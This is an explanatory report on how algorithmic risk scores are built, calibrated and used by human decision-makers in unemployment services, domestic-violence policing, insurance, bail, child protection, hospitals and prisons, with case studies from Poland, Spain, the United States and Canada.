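From 2014, Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. The software used 24 items of information. Eight, including age, gender and education, came from the person's registration, and a clerk entered the others during an interview. Clerks had to fit open answers into fixed lists, such as a list of 22 options for the main obstacle to finding work, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*.

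The software gave each answer 0 to 8 points and calculated a weighted total under each of two headings, "distance from the labour market" and "readiness" to enter or return to it. These two totals determined the person's profile. People in profile I, classed as close to finding work, mainly got help with job placement. People in profile II were eligible for most training and subsidised jobs. People in profile III faced the most serious difficulties, such as chronic illness or addiction, and in practice most job centres had little to offer them.

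This simple points system did not estimate a probability. The labour ministry did no statistical analysis of people's chances of finding work. Its internal documents show that it adjusted the formula until about 20% of people fell into profile I, 60% into profile II and 20% into profile III. It later changed the target to 15%, 70% and 15%, and expected the change to affect the classification of more than a tenth of unemployed people. The actual shares were 2%, 65% and 33%, according to the Berlin research institute HIIG.

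So a person could move between profiles because the ministry had changed its target, even though their job prospects had not changed. A job centre can't train everyone, so setting cut-offs to fit its budget is not unreasonable in itself. But the law said help should be appropriate to each person's needs, and the ministry kept the scoring rules secret until a court treated them as public information. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* argues that the scientific presentation of profiling hid a change in people's social rights.

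Clerks had the final say on the profile and had to justify a choice only if it differed from the computer's. They overrode the result in fewer than 1% of cases according to early figures, and in fewer than 4% according to later research. AlgorithmWatch reports that clerks mostly lacked the time to consider the results in detail, and also feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

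Some clerks chose answers during the interview so that the software would produce the profile they wanted. The override rate misses these cases because they count as agreement with the computer. Exercising judgement this way is risky, since nobody can review it and the unemployed person depends on finding a clerk who is willing to do it. Some offices treated the computer's answer as final, while others treated it as one part of a wider assessment.

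Much research on why people follow automated advice focuses on automation bias and other mental limitations. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, argues from the Polish case that context matters too. She identifies four influences on whether front-line staff can oversee a system: policy, the organisation, staff professionalism and the technology. A clerk in Poland could know that the profile was crude and still accept it because people were queuing outside and a supervisor might object.

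Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the profiling system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed. In 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system on the narrower ground that parliament, not a minister, should have specified which personal data it could use. Profiling ended in June 2019. By then it had become a routine procedure, according to *Profiling help for an unemployed person*.

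### Spain: a risk level that sets the level of protection

Spain's interior ministry launched VioGén in July 2007, according to the ministry's *Instrucción nº 1/2025 de la SES* (2025). Police use it to assess the risk that a man will attack the same woman again. In the version in use until 2025, an officer answered 35 questions on topics such as the severity of the abuse, the man's access to weapons and whether the woman was leaving him. The software then rated the risk "negligible", "low", "medium", "high" or "extreme".

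Each risk level comes with police duties. BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* reports that "medium" requires a follow-up within 30 days, "high" requires one within a week, and "extreme" requires police protection around the clock. In Málaga, where officers deal with about ten reports of gender violence a day, VioGén rates nine or ten women a month as "extreme", or roughly one for every thirty reports. A lower cut-off would protect more women, but each would need officers day and night.

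The *Guía de procedimiento de la valoración policial del riesgo 2020* (Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios, 2020), from the ministry's research office, describes the assessment as probabilistic and as an aid to the professional who decides. But the legal scholar Morondo Taramundi explains that police use the system, VioGén, both to determine the risk level and to assign the corresponding protection. An officer who accepts the level in effect accepts most of the protection plan. The BBC cites a 2014 study in which officers accepted VioGén's rating 95% of the time.

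Some women have died after receiving a rating that brought little protection. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) describes how police in Madrid accepted a "low" rating for Lobna Hemid in 2022 and sent her home without further protection. Her husband killed her seven weeks later. Lina, the woman in the BBC's report, had a "medium" rating when she died in a fire at her home in February 2025. Police arrested her former partner, who had allegedly started the fire three weeks after she went to the police, before the 30-day deadline for a follow-up. A court had also refused her a restraining order.

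The cases show how much depended on the risk label, but a few deaths cannot show whether the ratings are calibrated, since some women at low risk will still be attacked again. The head of the Málaga unit told the BBC that VioGén does fail, but she blamed the killer alone for Lina's death.

Eticas (2024), an organisation that studies the social effects of technology, tried to audit VioGén from outside after the ministry did not take up its offer of an internal audit. It worked with a group that supports survivors of domestic violence and used interviews and public records. It found that between 2003 and 2021, partners or former partners killed 71 women who had previously reported abuse. Those registered in VioGén had ratings of "negligible" or "medium".

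That finding is a good reason to investigate, but it can't be used to calculate an error rate. The period starts before VioGén existed, and a list of women who died leaves out women with the same ratings who came to no further harm. Juan José López-Ossorio, who heads the ministry's research on gender violence, dismisses the audit because it did not use VioGén's own data, which the ministry has rarely given to outside researchers. He also says that further violence becomes much less likely once a woman has reported a man and has police protection. This may well be true, and The Star reports that the system has reduced repeat attacks overall. That supports giving women protection, but does not show that the algorithm assigns protection to the right women.

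In January 2025 the government announced an overhaul after questions about the system's effectiveness, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). The new version, VioGén 2, no longer classifies any woman as at "no risk" and requires more detailed information from police (StopVAW, *Spain*, 2025). It is now in use, and the interior ministry has been training officers on it and the new protocol. A committee reviews the circumstances of each killing.

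Without the bottom label, a woman who would once have been rated "negligible" now gets at least the police response required at the next level up. The new version still bases the level of protection on the level of risk, so officers need time and support to challenge a rating that seems too low.

### The United States: a prediction as a target

The dispute over nH Predict concerns a forecast of time instead of a probability. The tool comes from naviHealth, which the insurer UnitedHealth bought in 2020. When a patient leaves hospital for a nursing home or rehabilitation centre, the tool compares them with earlier patients and predicts how long they will need to stay.

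In November 2023, families of former patients filed a proposed class action against UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota. They allege that the company used the predictions to stop paying for care that patients' own doctors considered necessary. They also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, and that more than 90% of the refusals they appealed were reversed. Even if both figures are right, 90% is not the tool's error rate. Out of 10,000 refusals, about 20 patients would have appealed and about 18 would have won. Those 20 may have had unusually strong cases, and the figures don't show how many of the other 9,980 refusals were wrong.

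The same month, Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the news site STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep stays within 3% of the predicted length, and later within 1%. One per cent of a 20-day stay is less than five hours. Even if the target applied only to the average, staff would have had to offset longer stays with shorter ones. A target like this turns a forecast into an instruction. It also makes the forecast's accuracy harder to check, because if the insurer stops paying on the predicted day, patients will appear to have needed exactly the predicted number of days.

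UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It describes the tool as a guide that helps staff tell families and care providers what help a patient may need. The company says it bases coverage on the terms of the patient's plan and the criteria of Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims, largely because federal Medicare law displaced them. He let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith proceed. The plan documents said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, so a court could examine whether the company had kept to those terms. Tunheim did not decide whether the families' account of how staff used the tool is true.

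### The case for consistent rules

Organisations have a serious reason to limit discretion, because without a rule the outcome may depend on which official handles the file. The Dutch probation service combines its tools with professional judgement to reduce unconscious bias and reliance on gut feeling. The criminologist Juan Jose Medina describes restraining orders in Spain as a "postcode lottery", because some courts grant them much more readily than others. The BBC reports that even VioGén's critics see the sense in a standard system. An override can also make a decision worse, since structured tools tend to outperform unaided judgement.

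But a consistent rule cannot account for anything the form leaves out, and a badly placed cut-off applies the same mistake to everyone. Poland did not even get much consistency, because local offices used the same software so differently.

Whether the rule sets a minimum or a maximum level of help seems to matter most. A rule that every woman with a "medium" rating must hear from the police within 30 days protects her from a careless officer and still allows an officer to call the next morning. Poland's profile III set a maximum. It closed off most forms of help, and a clerk who thought the person would benefit from training had to override the computer's classification to offer it. A minimum can become a maximum when staff are short of time, because a busy officer with many "high" cases has little reason to call a "medium" one before the deadline.

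## How people weigh a score they are free to reject

Most organisations let a person make the final decision, hoping they will follow the good scores and reject the bad ones. Researchers have studied judges, probation officers and child-protection workers in this role, and found that they sometimes follow bad scores and reject good ones.

### Trusting a score too much or too little

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two errors that automation bias can cause. In a commission error, the user acts on wrong advice despite evidence against it. For example, a doctor might order an invasive test because software flagged a patient whose notes already explain the symptom. In an omission error, the user fails to act because the tool raised no flag. Pilots in highly automated cockpits can make this error when they rely on the system's cues and stop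 looking for trouble themselves.

Anchoring is the tendency to keep an estimate close to a number seen earlier. Suppose a probation officer who would have put a man's risk at 30% sees a score of 60% and settles on 50%. This shift is sensible if the score contains information the officer lacked, but a mistake if the officer would have moved just as far towards an uninformative number.

Selective adherence means following advice only when it fits what the user already believes about a person. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of bail in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for black defendants than for white ones.

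Algorithm aversion is the tendency to ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes, even if unaided people make more. In research on forecasting MBA students' performance, some people still preferred human judgement even when they had clear evidence that the algorithm was more accurate.

Most studies of automation bias concern diagnosis in cockpits, clinics and control rooms, where a careful person could in principle find the truth at the time. Algorithm aversion has been found mostly in forecasts of human behaviour, which are often wrong no matter who makes them. Risk scores are forecasts too, so a finding that pilots trust their instruments too much is weak evidence that judges trust a risk score too much.

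### Why agreement does not measure deference

People often judge how much staff defer to a tool by how often they agree with it, but this can overstate deference because staff would sometimes reach the same result without seeing the tool's. For example, Spanish police accepted VioGén's rating 95% of the time, and Dutch probation staff matched OxRec in 78% of cases.

Suppose a worker and a tool each label 50% of cases "low", 30% "medium" and 20% "high", and their labels are unrelated. Both labels will be "low" in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of cases, "medium" in 9% and "high" in 4%, so they will agree by chance in 38% of cases.

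A competent worker and an accurate tool will often agree even if the worker never defers to the tool. Suppose each picks the correct label 90% of the time, and they make their mistakes independently, split evenly between the other two labels. Both are right in 81% of cases and make the same mistake in another 0.5%, so they agree 81.5% of the time. If each is right only 80% of the time, they still agree in 66% of cases.

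*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States. The tool recommended release in about 84% of cases and detention in the rest, and the judges' decisions matched its recommendations in 82% of cases. The figures imply that judges released roughly 82% of defendants. A judge who released that share at random would have matched the tool about 72% of the time.

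To measure deference, a researcher needs to know what the user would have done without the advice. One method is to compare people who score just above and just below a threshold. They are nearly alike, so a sudden change in decisions at that point probably comes from what the tool displays. In the bail court, the release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation changed from release to detention. If the judges had always followed the recommendation, it would have fallen by 100 points.

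Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases with and without a recommendation and found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 40% in marginal cases. Advice can therefore substantially affect close decisions even when judges reject it in many other cases.

### Call screeners with a faulty score

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let De-Arteaga and colleagues test whether child-protection hotline staff followed wrong scores. The staff decide which calls to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has shown them a score from 1 to 20, based on the estimated risks that the authorities will remove a child from home or that someone will report the child again. If the removal score is 18 or more, the screen labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", but staff can still decline to investigate if a supervisor approves.

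The tool did change decisions. Before it arrived, staff investigated 58% of the cases it would have flagged as mandatory, and afterwards they investigated 71%. The share of all calls they investigated stayed at around 45%, so the main change was in which families received a visit. Someone who saw only the 71% could easily have greatly overestimated the tool's influence.

The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the screen had sometimes shown the wrong score. The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had seen:

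| What the screen showed | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Score of 11–15, which was correct or too high | about 30% |
| Score of 11–15, which was too low | almost 60% |
| "Mandatory", all cases | 66% |
| "Mandatory", shown by mistake | 57% |

If staff had followed the screen blindly, they would have investigated the first two groups at the same rate. They investigated high-risk cases about as often when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. Social workers who visited the families opened a case for more than half of the families whose score of 11–15 was an underestimate, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

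Staff were less good at spotting scores that were too high. They noticeably corrected for these only at the top of the scale, and still investigated most (57%) of the cases wrongly marked "mandatory". Some of those families may have needed a visit for other reasons, so the 57% isn't an error rate.

Unlike many users, the workers could open the county's database and see the family history that the tool had misread, and they had learned to screen calls before the tool existed. A GP looking at a faulty QRISK2 result had little reason to suspect it. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether workers hired after the tool arrived would do as well.

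### What caseworkers said about the scores

Records of decisions don't show why people follow or reject a score. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports of suspected abuse or neglect. The county randomly chose which teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years.

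Caseworkers spent about 12 minutes on each report. They reviewed the family's history, read the new report and discussed what to do. Teams with access to the tool looked at the score only after reaching an initial decision, and then had to take it into account.

When a very high or very low score matched the team's decision, team members noted the match and moved on. The researchers never saw anyone question a score that agreed with the team. This is a mild form of selective adherence, since a tool can give the expected answer for bad reasons.

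The teams mostly ignored scores in the middle of the scale. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number for me", and another called such scores useless. One team, unsure about a complex case, found a score of 8 unhelpful. Yet children with scores below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal, and those with the top score of 20 had a 35% chance. The screen displayed these percentages, but caseworkers discussed only the number out of 20. Someone who reads a middle score as a 50% chance of removal greatly overestimates the risk.

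When the score contradicted their decision, caseworkers usually looked for faults in the tool. They argued that it lacked context and gave too much weight to old cases or to particular facts, such as a parent's drinking. Some of this criticism was right. The tool did not use the new report, so the score could not reflect that a child had just been injured or that a parent had recently stopped treatment. But caseworkers also expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, although the tool did not use that information.

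Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which the score changed the decision. In one, a team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker pointed out that nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the other, a score of 20 led a team to alert colleagues who were already looking into the family. In both cases, a high score led to more scrutiny.

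There was no statistically significant link between scores and decisions (p = 0.72), but with so few cases, the margin of error includes a threefold difference in the odds of investigation between the lowest and highest scores. The transcripts are better evidence that the scores had little influence, though they come from one county soon after the tool's launch, and the caseworkers knew they were being recorded.

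The caseworkers did not object to the tool in principle, so "algorithm aversion" may be too strong a term. Seeing the score last probably mattered. That order protects a team against anchoring, but by then the team has a decision to defend. Dutch probation software shows OxRec's result first.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a larger randomised trial, which found more effect. It covered 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors received the score alongside the usual case records. Access to the score increased foster placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the others. Later reports of maltreatment also fell, although this may be partly because some children no longer lived with their families. High scores mattered most, as in Douglas County, but in Northampton County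 they led to different decisions.

### Judges with other aims

In the early 2000s, courts in Virginia began using risk scores when sentencing people for certain crimes. For nonviolent offenders, a low score led to a recommendation to keep the person out of prison or jail. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared offenders whose scores fell on either side of the cutoff for this recommendation. Those who just qualified for it were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges followed fewer than half of all such recommendations.

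One reason was the defendants' age. Young people reoffend more, so the tool gave them higher scores. Judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency, because they consider young people less to blame. The tool raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. In a simulation where judges followed every recommendation, the increase was 15 points.

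A judge can accept that a 20-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think that prison would be unjust, because the judge has to consider blame as well as risk, which is all the tool estimates. So not all this leniency should be counted as poor prediction or automatic distrust of a machine.

Other departures from the scores are harder to defend. Racial disparities increased in the courts where the scores seemed to have the most influence. This was partly because black defendants had higher scores, and partly because judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards black defendants with the same scores.

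Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the tool reduced reoffending, and judges appeared to use it less over time. They also found that sentences for sex offenders became shorter overall, even though the tool could only authorise longer sentences for this group. One possible explanation is that judges could point to a low score to defend themselves politically if someone they released reoffended.

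Elections provide more evidence that judges respond to such pressures. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that bail judges facing competitive elections became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal shortly afterwards. The rate at which released defendants missed court or faced a new arrest hardly changed. The temporary shift in the judges' decisions is hard to attribute to automation bias, since their trust in the algorithm presumably did not change around elections.

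### Professionals advised by a biased tool

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight could correct discriminatory advice from AI tools. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The tools predicted how well people would perform at work or whether they would repay money, but the question of how people use biased advice also applies to risk scores.

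The researchers asked 528 members of the public to add up numbers and to play a game in which they could return borrowed money. They then trained four machine-learning models to predict who would do well, two of which used gender and nationality. The professionals chose whom to "hire" or "lend to" from 12 pairs of these people. Some had no tool, some had a "fair" one and others had a "generic" one that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told those with the generic tool that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

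The professionals followed the two tools to the same small extent. When a tool rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Most of them would have earned more in the experiment by always following the tool. This result may overstate the benefit of following such a tool in a real office, because the researchers had trained the tools on the same group of applicants.

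Weak influence still changed who was disadvantaged. Without a tool, the professionals favoured women over men. The fair tool removed this difference, while the generic tool led them to discriminate against women. The fair tool did not reduce bias based on nationality.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion instead of automation bias. They also describe selective adherence, in which users overrode the fair tool to suit their own preferences. The evidence for selective adherence is mixed, because personal preferences influenced people without a tool just as much. The professionals seem to have kept their usual biases and added a little of the tool's, so someone who rejects most of a tool's advice can still absorb some of its bias.

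### Whether overrides help

Even if users do not follow scores blindly, their overrides may make decisions worse. Angelova and colleagues measured this by comparing each bail judge with the tool at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared those decisions with releasing the 80% with the lowest scores. This separates skill from leniency, because a judge who only wants to release more people than the tool recommends can do so without changing its ranking.

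As in studies of the PSA, outcomes for detained people are missing. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The researchers could therefore use lenient judges' results to estimate what would have happened if strict judges had released more people.

On average, the judges' overrides raised the share of released people who missed court or faced a new arrest by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the tool, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides that were no better than random.

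The better judges were no more experienced than the weaker ones, and they overrode the tool about as often for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have made better use of information that the tool lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release.

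These judges had little opportunity to learn much beyond the data the tool used. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, without speaking to the defendant, and most hearings lasted less than five minutes. Overrides might be more useful where the decision-maker has time to investigate.

Studies of probation and prison services are also discouraging. *Predictive Validity of a General Risk/Needs Assessment Inventory on Sexual Offender Recidivism* (Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo, 2012) examined a tool that lets assessors replace its risk level with their own. Assessors raised the level much more often than they lowered it, and their changes made the predictions worse, especially for sex offenders. Some of their reasons had nothing to do with risk. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* (Orton, Hogan and Wormith, 2021) found a similar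 pattern among 40,539 people in Ontario. Assessors overrode the tool in 15.4% of cases, and 94.1% of those overrides increased the risk level.

The largest of these studies covers 259,571 people under federal supervision in the United States. Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment Overrides*, found that officers had overridden the tool in 10.6% of cases, nearly always upwards. For the people affected, the researchers compared how well the original and revised levels predicted a new arrest within two years:

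| Reason for override | People | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy on sex offenders | 12,321 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Officer's own judgement | 13,228 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| All overrides, including other policies | 27,480 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The fall to 0.51 is weak evidence about how well officers can predict. The policy allowed them to move sex offenders to the highest level, and they did so in 93% of these cases. When nearly everyone has the same level, the AUC must be close to 0.5. The policy may also reflect the greater harm of sexual offences, which an arrest count doesn't measure.

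The loss was smaller when officers used their own judgement, which is a fairer test. Their most common reason for raising the risk level was substance abuse, which the tool had already included in the score, so they counted it twice.

Closer supervision may have prevented some arrests and so made officers' correct overrides look wrong. Cohen and colleagues reject this explanation because the overall arrest rate was 15% under both the original and the revised levels. But both rates cover the same people with different labels, so they would be identical whether or not supervision worked, and the data leave the explanation open.

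Accepting a score blindly and overriding it unhelpfully are both errors, and an instruction that reduces one can increase the other. Telling the bail judges to follow every recommendation would probably have improved the average decision, but it would also have stopped the best judges from using what they knew. In Allegheny County, the same instruction would have left some high-risk children without a visit because a database query had returned a zero.

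## Use on people the score was not tested on

Even a judge or caseworker who weighs a score sensibly relies on a formula built from other people's records. If those people differed from the person being scored, the formula may rank people badly or give the wrong percentages, with no sign of the problem on the screen.

### How a new group can differ

The mildest kind of dataset shift is a different mix of people. Suppose a prison holds only people with prior convictions, and the toy formula's percentages for them, 23% for older people and 35% for those under 25, are still correct. Because the formula can now distinguish them only by age, its AUC falls from 0.63 to 0.57. A lower AUC in a new place can therefore mean that the people there are more alike, even if the formula's percentages are correct.

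The outcome can also be rarer or more common for everyone in the new group, in which case the score still ranks people correctly but its percentages are wrong. *New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis* reports this pattern in a test of a Dutch model for spotting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on 440 patients at a teaching hospital. Two versions of the model ranked patients well, with AUCs of 0.80 and 0.84, but the hospital had 1.4 to 1.5 times as many cases as they predicted.

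A change in the link between traits and outcome does more damage. In a hypothetical region where police charge people over trivial matters, a prior conviction doesn't help predict the outcome. The toy formula puts a 40-year-old with a prior conviction at 23% and a 22-year-old without one at 20%, but their actual risks are 12% and 20%. The formula ranks them in the wrong order because it overstates the 40-year-old's risk by 11 percentage points, though its estimate for the 22-year-old is correct.

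Definitions change too. If a hospital adopts a broader definition of sepsis, it will record more cases even though its patients are no sicker. The score may still rank patients well if the new definition adds cases of every kind, but not if it adds mostly cases that the formula rates as low-risk. Any of these changes can happen over time, as the drift in EuroSCORE's predictions showed.

### Correcting for a different base rate

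When only the base rate differs, a user can correct a score with one line of arithmetic. It uses odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

new odds = old odds × (new base odds / old base odds)

A score of 60% from a tool built on a group with a 20% base rate is too high for a group with a 5% base rate. The score's odds are 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5. The base-rate odds are 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25 in the original group and 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.053 in the new one. The corrected odds are therefore 1.5 × 0.053 / 0.25 = 0.32, which is a probability of about 24%. An official whose threshold for acting is 50% would act on the original score but not on the corrected one.

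The correction works because a score combines the base rate with evidence about the person. Dividing 1.5 by 0.25 gives 6, so this person's traits are six times as common among people with the outcome as among people without it. The correction keeps the 6 and replaces the base odds, which assumes that the 6 still holds in the new place. People with the outcome there must resemble people with the outcome in the old group, and likewise for people without it.

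This assumption fails if the base rate is lower only because fewer people have the risky traits. Suppose a region's prisons release few young people and few people with prior convictions, but the toy formula still gives each person's risk correctly. A 22-year-old with a prior conviction still has a 35% risk, and adjusting the score for the lower base rate would make it too low.

Canadian prison data provide a real example. The federal prison service uses a Criminal Risk Index, which adds up 38 items of criminal history, to help decide how intensive a rehabilitation programme a man needs. The Correctional Service of Canada's *Criminal Risk Index Validation for Indigenous and Non-Indigenous Men* (2023) followed 24,972 men for three years after their first release. Of the Indigenous men, 30% returned to federal custody for an offence, compared with 19% of the others. The third column below applies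 the base-rate correction to the figures for non-Indigenous men:

| Index score | Non-Indigenous men who returned | Corrected prediction for Indigenous men | Indigenous men who returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 5% | 9% | 12% |
| 8–13 | 13% | 21% | 18% |
| 14–17 | 21% | 33% | 28% |
| 18–21 | 28% | 42% | 34% |
| 22 or more | 35% | 50% | 42% |

Without the correction, the figures for non-Indigenous men are 5 to 7 points too low for Indigenous men in every band. With it, they are 8 points too high in the top two bands and still too low in the bottom one. The index is worse at distinguishing who will return among Indigenous men (an AUC of 0.64, against 0.69 for non-Indigenous men), so the two groups differ in the link between criminal history and return as well as in the base rate, which nobody could have learned from the base rates alone.

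### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. *External validation of a widely implemented proprietary sepsis prediction model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.63 for patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. At the alert threshold examined, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients.

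*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model scored between 0.47 and 0.83 in outside tests. Chance would score 0.5, so the model did slightly worse than chance in at least one place.

The difference in patients was probably only part of the problem. The model used antibiotic orders as a predictor, and a doctor who orders antibiotics usually already suspects an infection. Epic had also checked the model against a record of sepsis that was not based on clinical criteria, so some of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's may come from different definitions of the outcome.

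Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. It reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The new version beat the old one everywhere, but it still behaved very differently from place to place:

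| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases (out of 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

With these thresholds, a score of 30 would trigger an alert in Michigan and Oregon but not at Emory or MetroHealth. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases than it expected, or overwhelm its nurses with alerts. MetroHealth had the best AUC, but its alerts were correct less often than Oregon's because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

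All four systems had tuned the model on their own patients before switching it on, and large differences remained. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting infections that begin before the patient arrives, which made up more of the cases at Emory and MetroHealth. The Michigan and Oregon hospitals are specialist centres with more complicated patients.

The model also can't give reliable scores in the first hour of care without a blood count. In Michigan, 30% of the visits with sepsis met the definition within that hour and had no blood count, so the study left them out, and its AUC of 0.82 describes only the other 70%.

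These figures may slightly overstate how well the new version performs. The study counted a case as sepsis only if staff had ordered cultures and antibiotics, which an alert could prompt them to do. But sepsis rates did not rise after the switch, so this effect was probably small. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

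### A hundred heart models

*Using Different Data Sets to Test How Well Clinical Prediction Models Work* gives reason to doubt that Epic's first model was unusually bad. It draws on a Tufts University registry of 1,382 published models for cardiovascular disease. By March 2017, 58% of them had never been tested on outside data.

The researchers ran 158 tests of their own on 108 of the models, using patient data from clinical trials. A model's advantage over chance typically shrank by 30% when the new patients resembled the original ones and by 55% when they resembled them only distantly. Much of this loss occurred because the new patients were more like one another than the original patients were. Compared with what a correct model could have achieved for the same patients, the typical losses were 11% and 33%. The predicted risks were also inaccurate, with an average error of about half the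 average risk.

To find out whether such errors would matter to a doctor, the researchers calculated each model's net benefit, which is the number of people the model correctly flags minus a penalty for each false alarm. At a threshold of t, the penalty is t / (1 − t), the same weighting of mistakes used to set the threshold. At a threshold of 25%, three false alarms cancel out one correct flag.

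The toy score flags 150 people at that threshold, of whom 53 have a new conviction and 97 don't. Its net benefit is 53 − 97/3, or about 21 correct flags per 1,000 people. In the second region, where the starting value should be −3, the formula also flags 150 people, but only 25 have a new conviction. The net benefit there is 25 − 125/3, or about −17, so the agency would do better to supervise nobody.

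The Tufts project checked net benefit at three thresholds: the average risk in the new group, half of it and twice it. Only 22 of 132 evaluations (17%) were beneficial or neutral at all three. This is a demanding test, since a clinic that uses a single threshold needs the model to work only at that one. People who join clinical trials may also be less varied than ordinary patients. Even so, a doctor who used one of these models unchanged would have had little reason to expect it to help at whatever threshold the clinic had chosen.

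Updating the models fixed much of the problem. The simplest update changes the formula's starting value so that the average prediction matches the new base rate. This alone removed the harm at the middle threshold for every model. At the other two thresholds, a substantial risk of harm remained unless the researchers also changed the slope by multiplying the rest of the formula by a constant. A constant below 1 pulls very high and very low predictions towards the average, which helps when the traits are less predictive in the new group than in the old one.

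### Ewert v. Canada

Jeffrey Ewert, who is Métis (one of Canada's Indigenous peoples), is serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder. He objected that the prison service had assessed him with five tools, including the VRAG, Static-99 and a psychopathy checklist, that were built and tested mostly on non-Indigenous people. The prison service had used the results in decisions about his security level, escorted absences and parole.

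The Supreme Court of Canada's *Ewert v. Canada* (2018) shows how little anyone knew about the tools' accuracy for Indigenous prisoners. Stephen Hart, the psychologist from the dispute over the VRAG's margins of error, testified as Ewert's expert that cultural differences probably affected the tools to some degree, but he could not say whether the effect was trivial or serious. The prison service had known of the concern since 2000. Because of it, the service had studied some other tools and stopped using them on Indigenous prisoners, but it had done no research on these five.

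Canadian law requires the service to "take all reasonable steps" to ensure that its information about prisoners is accurate. An appeal court had ruled against Ewert because he had not shown that the tools gave false results. The Supreme Court held that he did not have to, and that the service broke the law by doing nothing when it had good reason to doubt the tools and could have studied them. The government also argued that "accurate" was the wrong word for a statistical score, which can only predict more or less well. The judges replied that the service must take steps to rely on scores that predict well.

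Two of the nine judges disagreed. They read the law as requiring correct records, such as a prisoner's actual test scores, but not checks on whether the tests work.

Ewert lost his constitutional claims because he could not prove that the tools exaggerated the risk posed by Indigenous prisoners. Nobody had checked, and that same lack of research had won him his other claim. The Court noted that the tools might instead underestimate the risk, which would endanger the public. It told the service to study the tools if it wanted to keep using them, and warned that the service might have to restrict or abandon them depending on the results.

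### What the prison service did next

The service commissioned outside academics to review 91 studies of 22 tools. Most of the tools met at least a minimum standard for Indigenous people, but the tools generally predicted less well for them than for others, according to the *Annual Report 2023-24* (2024) of the Office of the Correctional Investigator, Canada's prison ombudsman. The Office complained that six years after the judgment, the service had still not publicly responded to it. The service had no tool designed for Indigenous prisoners and no timetable for developing one.

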